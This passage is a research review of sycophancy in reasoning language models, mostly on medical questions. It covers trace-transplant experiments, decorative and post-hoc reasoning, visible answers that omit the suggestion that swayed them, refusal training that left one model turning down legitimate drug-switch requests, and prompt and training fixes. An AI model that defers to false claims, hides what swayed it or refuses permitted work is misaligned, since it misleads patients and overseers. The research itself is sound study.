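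*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) located the sentences that commit a small reasoning model to the user's wrong answer. They cluster in the first 5% to 15% of the trace, so much of what follows may be justification for that answer. A language model classified 41% of these sentences as "false rationalization", but the term was defined as plausible-sounding, incorrect reasoning, which a model that was honestly persuaded would also write.

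Feng and colleagues used the internal states of their three small models to estimate which answer each model favoured at ten points along its reasoning. When a model ended on the user's answer, it had favoured that answer more strongly as it wrote, and in some cases it had first favoured its own. This fits persuasion better than an answer fixed from the start. But the researchers grouped the traces by their final answer, so any trace that began by favouring a different answer was bound to show a shift.

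They also found that a suggestion made the models favor the user's answer before they had written a word. Both processes are probably involved, with the suggestion giving the model an initial preference that then strengthens or reverses as it reasons.

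## Experiments on whether reasoning produces or justifies the suggested answer

Some researchers have changed a model's reasoning trace, or the prompt around it, and checked whether the answer changed too. They did this to test whether the reasoning led the model to the suggested answer or only justified it.

Suppose the model has told the woman with the swollen calf that she is having a panic attack. A researcher could delete her remark from the prompt, keep the first part of the trace and let the model continue. If the reasoning produced the answer, the error is in the trace, and the model should still tend to diagnose panic as soon as the kept part contains a bad step, even an early one. If her remark fixed the answer and the reasoning only justified it, the model should go back to diagnosing a clot, unless the kept part already states the conclusion. An answer fixed by her remark should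 also change little if the researcher changes the reasoning but leaves the remark in the prompt.

Neither test is perfect. A well-written justification can persuade a new reader, including the same model on a fresh run, so a trace might carry the error to a new prompt even if it never influenced the original answer. A model can also work out a deleted step again, so deleting it might have little effect on the answer even if the original reasoning did influence it.

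### Bare assertions and fabricated evidence on the same questions

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared two kinds of misleading sentence. They used 8,627 questions from MedMisBench, which includes a fabricated clinical claim for one wrong option of each question. They also wrote a bare assertion for the same option, such as "The correct answer is D." Each model answered every question with no added sentence, with each false sentence, and with a true version of each.

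The experiments tested three reasoning models. R1-14B is a small open model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, and GPT-OSS-120B is a larger open model. GPT-5.4, run at medium effort, is a closed model whose reasoning trace is hidden. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong option that the false sentences supported.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Chose that option with nothing added | With fabricated evidence | With a bare assertion |
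|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 47.4% | 12.0% | 62.8% | 73.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.4% | 8.1% | 42.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1% | 5.2% | 21.5% | 48.6% |

Random variation explains little of this. On 444 questions that R1-14B first got right, it switched to the target option 5.2% of the time when asked again and 86.0% of the time when given the bare assertion. R1-14B also seems to have done little to check the assertions, since it adopted true ones only modestly more often than false ones. All three models adopted the true assertions more than 88% of the time.

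Surprisingly, a sentence that gave no reason misled every model more than a sentence that gave one. The wording may explain this, because the sentence without a reason sounds like an answer key, as Afolabi and colleagues' hints did. But when Lopez and colleagues had a clinician name a wrong disease, GPT-5's chat version accepted the diagnosis much less often if the clinician gave no reasons.

The source of the assertion mattered even more. A bare assertion attributed to a clinical guideline raised GPT-5.4's choice of the wrong option by 71 points, and one with no source raised it by 53. "The patient states that the correct answer is A" raised it by only 4. The other two models also gave patients' assertions much less weight. The 48.6% in the table therefore averages very different situations and is a poor predictor of how GPT-5.4 would respond to a patient's guess. The result for the patient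 version is also a poor predictor, because patients don't name option letters, and a model could ignore such an odd sentence without generally resisting patients' suggestions.

### Which suggestions the models mention

Linzmayer and Elhadad then took 1,153 questions whose false claims had no stated source, and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each trace and visible answer mentioned the added sentence. The two open models mentioned it in 81% to 98% of their traces. Their visible answers mentioned it much less often, especially when the sentence was a bare assertion.

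| Model | Visible answers that mention the fabricated evidence | Visible answers that mention the bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 90% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 13% |

Some of the difference between the columns comes from how a mention was defined. For fabricated evidence, repeating the claim counted as a mention, even if the model presented it as its own knowledge, and it is hard to argue from a claim without repeating it. For a bare assertion, the model had to refer to the assertion itself, which it could argue for option D without doing. The higher rates for fabricated evidence therefore don't mean that the models acknowledged its influence more often.

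Among answers that didn't mention the added sentence, 61% to 88% had adopted the suggested option when the sentence was a bare assertion, depending on the model, but only 2% to 15% had when it gave fabricated evidence. The omission alone therefore doesn't show whether a model followed the suggestion. A separate monitoring model detected misled answers best when it could read an open model's reasoning trace.

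### Moving a trace to a prompt without the suggestion

Some traces never mention the suggestion but still end on the suggested answer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, devised a way to test how much of the suggestion's influence such a trace carries. The method, called transplant resampling, has five steps:

1. Find a trace that ends on the suggested wrong answer without mentioning the suggestion.
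2. Cut it after a chosen sentence and discard the rest.
3. Put the remaining part after the same question, in a prompt without the suggestion.
4. Let the model finish from there many times, and count how often it gives the suggested answer.
5. Repeat with cuts at other points in the trace.

The new prompt doesn't contain the suggestion, so any increase over the model's usual rate of giving the suggested answer must come from the transplanted text.

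Macar and colleagues applied this to R1-14B on 40 general-knowledge questions, with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the transplanted part got longer, and the increase was usually gradual. They interpret this as "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, that together lead to the wrong answer. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a reconsideration, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. This interpretation combines parts of both accounts, since the hint biases the reasoning but the reasoning still helps produce the answer.

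Linzmayer and Elhadad applied the method to medical questions. For each kind of false sentence, they chose 20 R1-14B traces from questions where the sentence had raised the rate of the wrong answer by more than 20 percentage points. They cut each trace after every fourth sentence and had the model finish it 30 times from each cut.

The wrong answer reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the reasoning trace (median 0.35) when the suggestion came with fabricated evidence, and almost three quarters of the way through (median 0.72) when it was a bare assertion.

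The result for fabricated evidence supports the view that reasoning produces the answer rather than justifies it. The early part of the trace alone misled the model half the time, even though neither the prompt nor the trace stated the false claim. The model had presumably built on the claim without repeating it, perhaps by interpreting a finding as the claim suggested.

The result for bare assertions fits justification better, because most of the trace wasn't enough to mislead the model once the assertion was removed. But reasoning often settles on an answer late even without a suggestion, and the experiment had no clean traces for comparison. A good control would be clean traces that ended on the same wrong option, which R1-14B chose in 12% of its clean runs. If those traces also reached 50% only near the end, the late rise would not be specific to assertions.

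The sample is also limited to 40 traces in which one 14-billion-parameter model, R1-14B, adopted the wrong answer without mentioning the added false sentence. Most R1-14B traces mention the sentence, so the researchers had to run each question ten times with it to find enough that did not. The results might differ for traces that openly discuss the suggestion.

### Putting correct reasoning back

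In the reverse experiment, Linzmayer and Elhadad left the suggestion in the prompt and supplied reasoning from another 40 R1-14B traces that had ended on a different answer. As they added more of each trace, the probability of the wrong answer fell, reaching 50% after 29% of the trace when the suggestion came with fabricated evidence and after 55% when it was a bare assertion.

After a complete reasoning trace that resisted the suggestion, the median probability of the wrong answer was 3% when the suggestion came with fabricated evidence, but still 28% when it was a bare assertion. If the answer depended only on the reasoning, both figures should be close to zero. The assertion apparently still influenced the answer directly, as expected if the reasoning justifies the answer rather than producing it.

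*Talked Out of the Truth* reports a similar experiment with models that read images. It replaced the reasoning a model had written under pressure with the correct reasoning the same model had written before anyone suggested an answer. The user's wrong claim stayed in the prompt, and the model wrote only a final answer. The test covered three models and used only questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure.

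On mathematical figures, the correct reasoning restored 79.2% of the right answers, so the wrong answers there mostly depended on the wrong reasoning. GPT-5.4-Mini returned to the right answer in only about half of its cases, while the other two models did so in nearly all of theirs. On pathology images, the correct reasoning restored only 31.4% of the right answers. In the other cases, the models gave the user's answer even when given their own correct reasoning.

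The pathology questions had yes-or-no answers, which may explain part of the difference. A mathematical derivation constrains the answer at several steps, but the reasoning behind a "yes" may do little more than describe the image, and the user's claim directly contradicts that description. The woman's case is probably in between, because the calf, the flight and the oxygen reading together support a diagnosis of a clot but don't prove it.

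A flat statement of the wrong answer was also the hardest kind of pressure to undo. The share of cases that correct reasoning recovered was 24.6 percentage points lower than for other kinds of pressure. Together with the 28% left over in R1-14B, this is fairly good evidence that a flat statement affects the answer partly through something other than the written reasoning.

### Right reasoning followed by a wrong answer

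Sometimes a model's reasoning stays correct without any help and the answer changes anyway, which neither account predicts. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged Qwen3-32B eight times in a row on each of 700 general-knowledge questions, once with thinking on and once with it off. When the model first abandoned a correct answer, its reasoning still reached that answer in 50.7% of cases with thinking on and 12.8% with thinking off.

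Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates this gap between the trace and the answer, but the abandonment rates suggest a less worrying explanation. The model abandoned 30.1% of its answers with thinking off and 12.0% with it on. Per 100 questions, turning thinking on reduced abandoned answers without correct reasoning from about 26 to 6, while those with correct reasoning rose from about 4 to 6. Thinking therefore seems mainly to have prevented abandonment without correct reasoning, so cases with correct reasoning made up a larger share of those that remained.

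Some of the mismatches may also be due to chance, because models usually pick each word partly at random and occasionally write an unlikely one. In 84% of the mismatched cases, the correct letter was the most likely choice just before the model wrote its answer. Whatever the cause, a patient who can't see the trace gets the wrong answer without knowing that the reasoning supported a clot.

### Where in a trace agreement sets in

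Duszenko tried to find the sentence at which a model turns to the user's answer, using four small reasoning models and school science questions. A plain "I think it's X" didn't reliably mislead these models, so the user first described personal worries or experiences and then suggested a wrong answer.

For each sentence in a trace, the model finished the reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. The importance of the sentence is

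share of correct answers from before it − share of correct answers from after it.

If 16 of 20 continuations are correct before a sentence and 5 of 20 are correct after it, the sentence's importance is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. A sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 is a "sycophantic anchor", and one that raises accuracy by at least 0.5 is an anchor for correct reasoning.

In one example, a user asked which geological events are most common at the edges of tectonic plates. The user suggested tidal waves and sedimentation, and said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village. The model at first favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but in its fifth sentence it mentioned the village and began to favour the user's answer. It later wrote that earthquakes and volcanoes were "definitely related" but still agreed with the user.

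In the model that Duszenko examined most closely, 87% of the traces that ended in agreement contained at least one anchor, compared with 13% of those that stayed correct. This is good evidence against the idea that the suggestion alone determines the answer. A change of 0.5 is possible only if at least half of the continuations were correct either before or after the anchor sentence. In most of the traces that ended in agreement, the model could therefore still have reached the right answer after reading the suggestion and starting to reason.

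It is less clear that an anchor commits the model to anything. Duszenko counted 1,822 anchors of both kinds, most of them sycophantic. The percentages above imply that they came from about 140 traces, or roughly 13 per trace. Accuracy can fall by half that many times in one trace only if it recovers in between, so the model may have wavered repeatedly. The scoring may also have been noisy, because the same small model graded its own answers.

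Duszenko also trained classifiers to predict from the models' internal states whether they would agree with the suggested answer. At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, the classifiers were right 55% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the anchor, they were right 73% to 78% of the time. Duszenko concludes that the prompt doesn't determine agreement. That seems right, but 68% is well above chance, which fits the initial preference that Feng and colleagues found.

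### Changing the reasoning when nobody suggests an answer

Xu and colleagues tested whether reasoning affects medical answers at all, using 14 models and four sets of medical questions with no suggested answers. To defer to a suggestion and then rationalize it, a model must be able to write reasoning that its answer doesn't depend on. If models already do this on questions without a suggestion, it is more plausible that they also do it when given one.

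The researchers altered a model's own reasoning by cutting it in half, deleting a step, changing a number, inserting an irrelevant note or swapping two steps. They then removed the final answer and had the model continue. The table shows average accuracy for five models of similar size from the Llama family.

| Model | Kind | Accuracy with original reasoning | Accuracy with altered reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
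| Llama-3.1-8B | general | 51% | 50% |
| Med42-8B | medical | 66% | 66% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | medical | 50% | 46% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | medical and reasoning | 55% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | reasoning | 60% | 60% |

Across all 14 models, the median change was about zero. Asking nine of the models to reason step by step also didn't make them more accurate than asking for the answer directly. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the choice of answer, but they don't claim that it misleads readers.

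Accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change, because answers that become wrong can cancel out answers that become right. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, Med42 changed its answer in 23% of cases, compared with 5% when they only inserted an irrelevant note. For the general model Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 17% and 1%. The reasoning evidently influenced some of these models' answers, even if it didn't make them more accurate. Llama-3.1-8B changed 26% of its answers after a cut but also 16% after an irrelevant note, so instability probably explains much of the change.

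HuatuoGPT-o1 and the DeepSeek model kept their original answer after at least one of three cuts to the reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 87% for Llama. The mildest cut left three quarters of it, which may often have been enough to reveal the answer, so this is weak evidence that either model had decided before it reasoned.

The alterations were also mild. A changed number may not matter to the diagnosis, and a model can work out a missing step from the question. Macar and colleagues ran similar tests in experiments on whether models would resort to blackmail. Sentences that the model generated at that point affected its decision much more than sentences the researchers wrote or took from other traces, which had little effect. Experiments that use artificial edits may therefore underestimate how much reasoning matters. This concern applies more to inserted notes and altered numbers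 than to cuts, because cuts leave only the model's own words.

A model that defers writes an argument for a wrong answer, but none of Xu and colleagues' edits supplied one. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested removing a model's reasoning and replacing it with incorrect reasoning, on questions outside medicine. Removal changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set. Replacement changed more, including over half of every model's answers on a task about spotting anachronisms. A model can thus have an answer before it reasons and still abandon it when its reasoning supports a different one.

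This makes Xu and colleagues' results compatible with the transplants. A model may not need its reasoning to answer an ordinary exam question, but a bad argument in the trace can still lead it to the wrong answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when nine open models internally settled on an answer with when the answer appeared in their traces. The two points often differed, most commonly because the model kept reasoning after it had settled.

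Medical training doesn't clearly change how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning. In Xu and colleagues' test, altering the reasoning had little effect on the accuracy of the medical models Med42 and HuatuoGPT-o1, as with Llama, a general model. OpenBioLLM lost more accuracy, but that may be because its reasoning was very short, at about 21 words. A more direct test would insert the same misleading reasoning into a medical model and the general model it was built from. If medical knowledge protects against bad reasoning, the medical model should return to the correct diagnosis more often. No published study seems to have tried this, although the weights of HuatuoGPT-o1 and Llama are public.

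## Experiments that change training or prompts

If a short round of training or one sentence in a prompt can change how often a model defers without changing its medical knowledge or way of reasoning, then deference is at least partly separate from both. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When helpfulness backfires*, using requests about drugs rather than diagnoses. Each request rested on a false claim that the models had enough knowledge to reject.

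### Letters about two names for one drug

The researchers chose 50 drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen. In an earlier test, all five models had matched such names almost perfectly. The researchers then asked the models to write a persuasive letter telling people that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic instead. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter every time, and Llama-3-8B wrote it in 47 of 50 cases. Llama-3-70B did best, but refused only 21 of the 50 requests.

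Two additions to the prompt changed this. One gave the model permission to refuse, and the other told it to first recall how the two drug names were related. With permission alone, GPT-4 refused 32 requests and GPT-4o refused 31, while the Llama models hardly changed. With both additions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 and explained that the drugs were the same. Llama-3-70B refused 46 and GPT-4o-mini refused 31. Llama-3-8B also began to refuse, but mostly without giving the right reason.

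The larger models evidently had the knowledge but didn't use it until the prompt included a reminder. Such a reminder has limited practical use, because whoever writes it has to know which fact matters. For example, hospital staff would have to think of a clot before they could remind a model that a swollen calf points to one.

### Three hundred refusals

Chen and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B on 300 false requests, each paired with the reply a GPT model had given when the prompt contained both additions. They estimate that training Llama this way would cost less than $10 in rented computing. The table shows how the two models handled false requests about cancer drugs, which were not in the training examples.

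| Model | Refused before training | Refused after | Refused with the right reason after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 100% | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B | 30% | 99% | 70% |

The training also carried over to singers, writers and places with two names, so the models had learned more than a list of drugs. Their scores barely changed on ten general and biomedical tests, including all three steps of the US medical licensing exam. This is good evidence that a model can become much harder to mislead without knowing more medicine. Neither model is a reasoning model, so the improvement didn't require long reasoning.

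The results on legitimate requests were less encouraging. Chen and colleagues wrote 20 requests in which switching drugs made sense, half of them based on real safety recalls. The trained GPT-4o-mini carried out 15 and the trained Llama 12. The researchers call this a successful balance and point out that the models explained their refusals, but Llama turned down 8 of 20 reasonable requests, so it had also become too quick to refuse. All 300 training examples were requests the models should refuse, so none showed them when to comply.

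A letter described as "illogical" may still be sensible, depending on the facts. For example, a manufacturer can recall a contaminated brand while the generic version remains safe.

A suggested diagnosis is harder to judge than any of these requests. A model needs only one fact to reject the letter about Tylenol, but no single fact rules out a panic attack in the woman with the swollen calf. Training a model to refuse false equivalences may therefore do little to help it when it has to weigh several findings.

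### Friendlier models make more mistakes

Training can also make a model more deferential, even when nobody intends it to. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with a chatbot and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer, more empathetic tone while keeping the content. They then trained five general models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and two sizes of Llama-3.1.

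One of the four test sets was 500 medical exam questions, reworded so that, for example, "a 15-year-old boy" became the user's brother. The warm models' error rate on these questions was 8.6 percentage points higher than the original models', even though the user had not suggested an answer. This was the largest increase in any of the four sets.

When users stated a false belief, the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. This figure pools medical questions with trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so the effect on suggested diagnoses could be larger or smaller. The warm models already made 6.8 points more errors when the user expressed neither a belief nor an emotion, so extra deference to the belief accounts for only about 4 points of the gap. When a user mentioned feeling sad but stated no belief, the gap was 11.9 points, so sadness added about as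 much as a false belief.

To rule out other causes, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. Apart from the smallest Llama, the warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. A company could therefore train a medical chatbot to be warmer, find its general test scores unchanged and miss the damage. Asking for warmth in the system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

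*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined preference training in which one model had written the preferred replies. The trained model picked up that model's tendency to give in to pushback, although an audit of the data found no overt instances of it and only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. This makes it more plausible that a medical model could inherit resistance or deference from the model that wrote its training answers. But MedGemma learned from a larger model's answers by a different method, so the result doesn't explain its advantage over Gemma 3.

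### Telling the model that the clinician may be wrong

Most hospitals can't retrain a model, but they can change its prompt. Lopez and colleagues reused the clinician's notes that left out the correct diagnosis to test three prompt changes. The first described the user in the system prompt as an inexperienced clinician prone to omissions and errors. The second put a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the notes. The third combined the two. They tested the chat version of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking, and Gemini 3 Flash at its low setting.

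The misleading notes made GPT-5 list the correct diagnosis 10.4 percentage points less often and Gemini 2.9 points less often. All three warnings eliminated both drops. So on this measure, adding a sentence to the prompt helped GPT-5's chat version at least as much as switching to the reasoning model.

When the researchers added the same warnings to expert notes that contained the correct diagnosis, all three models kept the full benefit of those notes, so the warnings didn't make them ignore clinicians in general. The models kept this benefit both in listing the diagnosis and in ranking it first, so they weren't just adding the expert's suggestions to the bottom of their lists. This is better than the result of refusal training, which made models refuse some legitimate requests.

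Claude listed the correct diagnosis in 70.5% of runs with no notes and 67.3% with misleading ones. With the statement of uncertainty, the figure rose to 73.0%, and with both warnings to 73.6%. The difference from the unaided model, which the paper describes as marginally significant, was oddly an improvement, perhaps because the warning led Claude to consider more alternatives.

The warnings helped much less with the diagnosis that the models ranked first. Claude ranked the correct diagnosis first in 35.9% of runs with unmarked misleading notes and in 40.3% to 43.0% with the warnings. GPT-5 and Gemini improved little or not at all, so for them the warning restored the correct diagnosis to the list without moving it to the top. A patient who reads only the first line would miss it there, though a doctor might still notice it.

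The warnings also reduced how often the models repeated the harmful next steps in the notes. The table gives averages for the three models.

| Worst harm the step could cause | Repeated in any of 20 runs, no warning | With a warning | Repeated in more than half, no warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 53.1% | 20.7% | 23.2% | 2.8% |
| Moderate | 53.5% | 19.0% | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Severe | 31.1% | 23.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
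| Death | 29.6% | 23.5% | 3.7% | 2.9% |

The improvement is smallest for potentially fatal steps. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of these at least once without a warning, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with one, depending on the wording. The percentages imply that there were only 27 such steps, so the apparent increase from 40.7% to 51.9% is a difference of three steps. Claude responded best, repeating no more than 18% of the steps at any level of harm.

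Lopez and colleagues suggest that software could ask doctors to flag when they are unsure. That would miss doctors who are confident but wrong, so always adding a warning seems safer, especially as the warning did no harm when the notes were good. The experiment didn't include patients, so we can't assume the same for them. It also didn't test the warnings in an argument after the diagnosis, so their effect on corrigibility is unknown.

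### Instructions that overshoot

The wording of a warning matters, because a model can follow it too literally or not at all. *EchoBench*'s instruction never to accept an unchecked claim helped GPT-4.1 considerably but LLaVA-Med hardly at all. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested six models on moral judgements, preferences and debates in which the user's phrasing took one side for granted. Compared with no instruction, a plain instruction against sycophancy made Llama agree with the user more and made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus disagree more. A prompt that led the models through counterfactual reasoning, by having them consider how things might be otherwise, worked better and removed nearly all of the effect of the user's phrasing in most cases.

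An instruction can also make a model ignore valid corrections. In two of their four prompt versions, Joy and Farhan told the model to "ignore additional comments, opinions, or corrections" from the user about the medical question. A model that obeyed would keep its answer under pressure and score well, but it would also keep a diagnosis of panic after the woman corrected it. A warning that the user may be wrong is safer because the model can still check what the user says.

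### Training a model to resist pressure and still follow evidence

The same difficulty arises in training. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* trained four small general models on pairs of better and worse replies. One version rewarded keeping a correct answer when the user objected without evidence, another rewarded correcting a wrong answer after a reference note, and a third combined the two. The table shows some results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points. None of the questions were specifically medical.

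| Training | Question set | Change in correct answers given up | Change in wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 |
| Resist pressure | facts about little-known subjects | −41.9 | +9.6 |
| Follow evidence | mathematics | +11.7 | +15.0 |
| Both | fact-checking | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Both | facts about little-known subjects | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Both | mathematics | +11.1 | +7.3 |

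On the fact-checking questions, training Llama to resist pressure made it far worse at using evidence. On little-known subjects, both abilities improved, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Combined training helped but didn't reliably solve the problem. Qwen3-8B, already the most resistant of the four models, gave in more often on every question set after it was trained to resist.

The paper attributes the trade-off to components inside the models, many of which drive both kinds of change. In *Room to Reconsider*, the two changes did not occur together when models could finish reasoning, so allowing longer replies might reduce the trade-off.

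Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, designed a reward that treats resisting pressure and following evidence as separate goals. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Write two passages of evidence for each question, one supporting each side.
2. Record how the model answers with each passage when nobody applies pressure.
3. Add a user who claims authority and insists on one side.
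4. Reward the model for staying close to its unpressured answer to the same passage.

When the passage contradicts the user, the model earns the reward only if it follows the evidence over the user. Repeating one answer doesn't work, because the right answer changes with the passage. The researchers also penalized vague replies and added a preliminary training stage after finding that models could otherwise collapse into short, hedging answers.

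The trained models included versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which are reasoning models. On factual questions, DeepSeek-R1's drift under pressure fell from 0.0143 to 0.0098 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference between its answers to opposing passages rose from 0.40 to 0.46, so it also became more responsive to evidence. However, the drift was already tiny before training, and the same automatic comparison of replies supplied both the reward and these scores. More convincing evidence comes from a separate test with unfamiliar forms of pressure, in which the training reduced deference to a suggested answer by up to 17 points across the models. The training questions covered mathematics, physics, politics and matters of opinion, so whether the method works for diagnoses is still unknown.

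### Clinical examples in which somebody is wrong

*TD-DPO* (2026) studies therapy for autistic children, where a therapist shouldn't praise a wrong answer or follow the child off the subject. Lai, Lai and colleagues trained three general chat models first on clinical dialogues and then on pairs of replies that differed in only a few words, giving extra weight to those words. An expert judged how often each model avoided both mistakes in 182 test dialogues. The original models avoided both 30% to 35% of the time. This rose to 57% to 65% after training on the clinical dialogues and to 89% to 93% after training on the pairs.

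The first improvement is more interesting for medical models in general. It came from ordinary clinical training, without any pairs aimed at deference, but the dialogues showed therapists responding to children who were wrong. Medical exam questions contain nothing comparable, so conversations in which a doctor listens to a patient's mistaken theory and explains the evidence against it might teach a model more about resisting suggestions than another 200,000 exam questions.

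The child gives a wrong or evasive reply in all 182 test dialogues, so the results don't show whether the trained models still recognize a correct answer.
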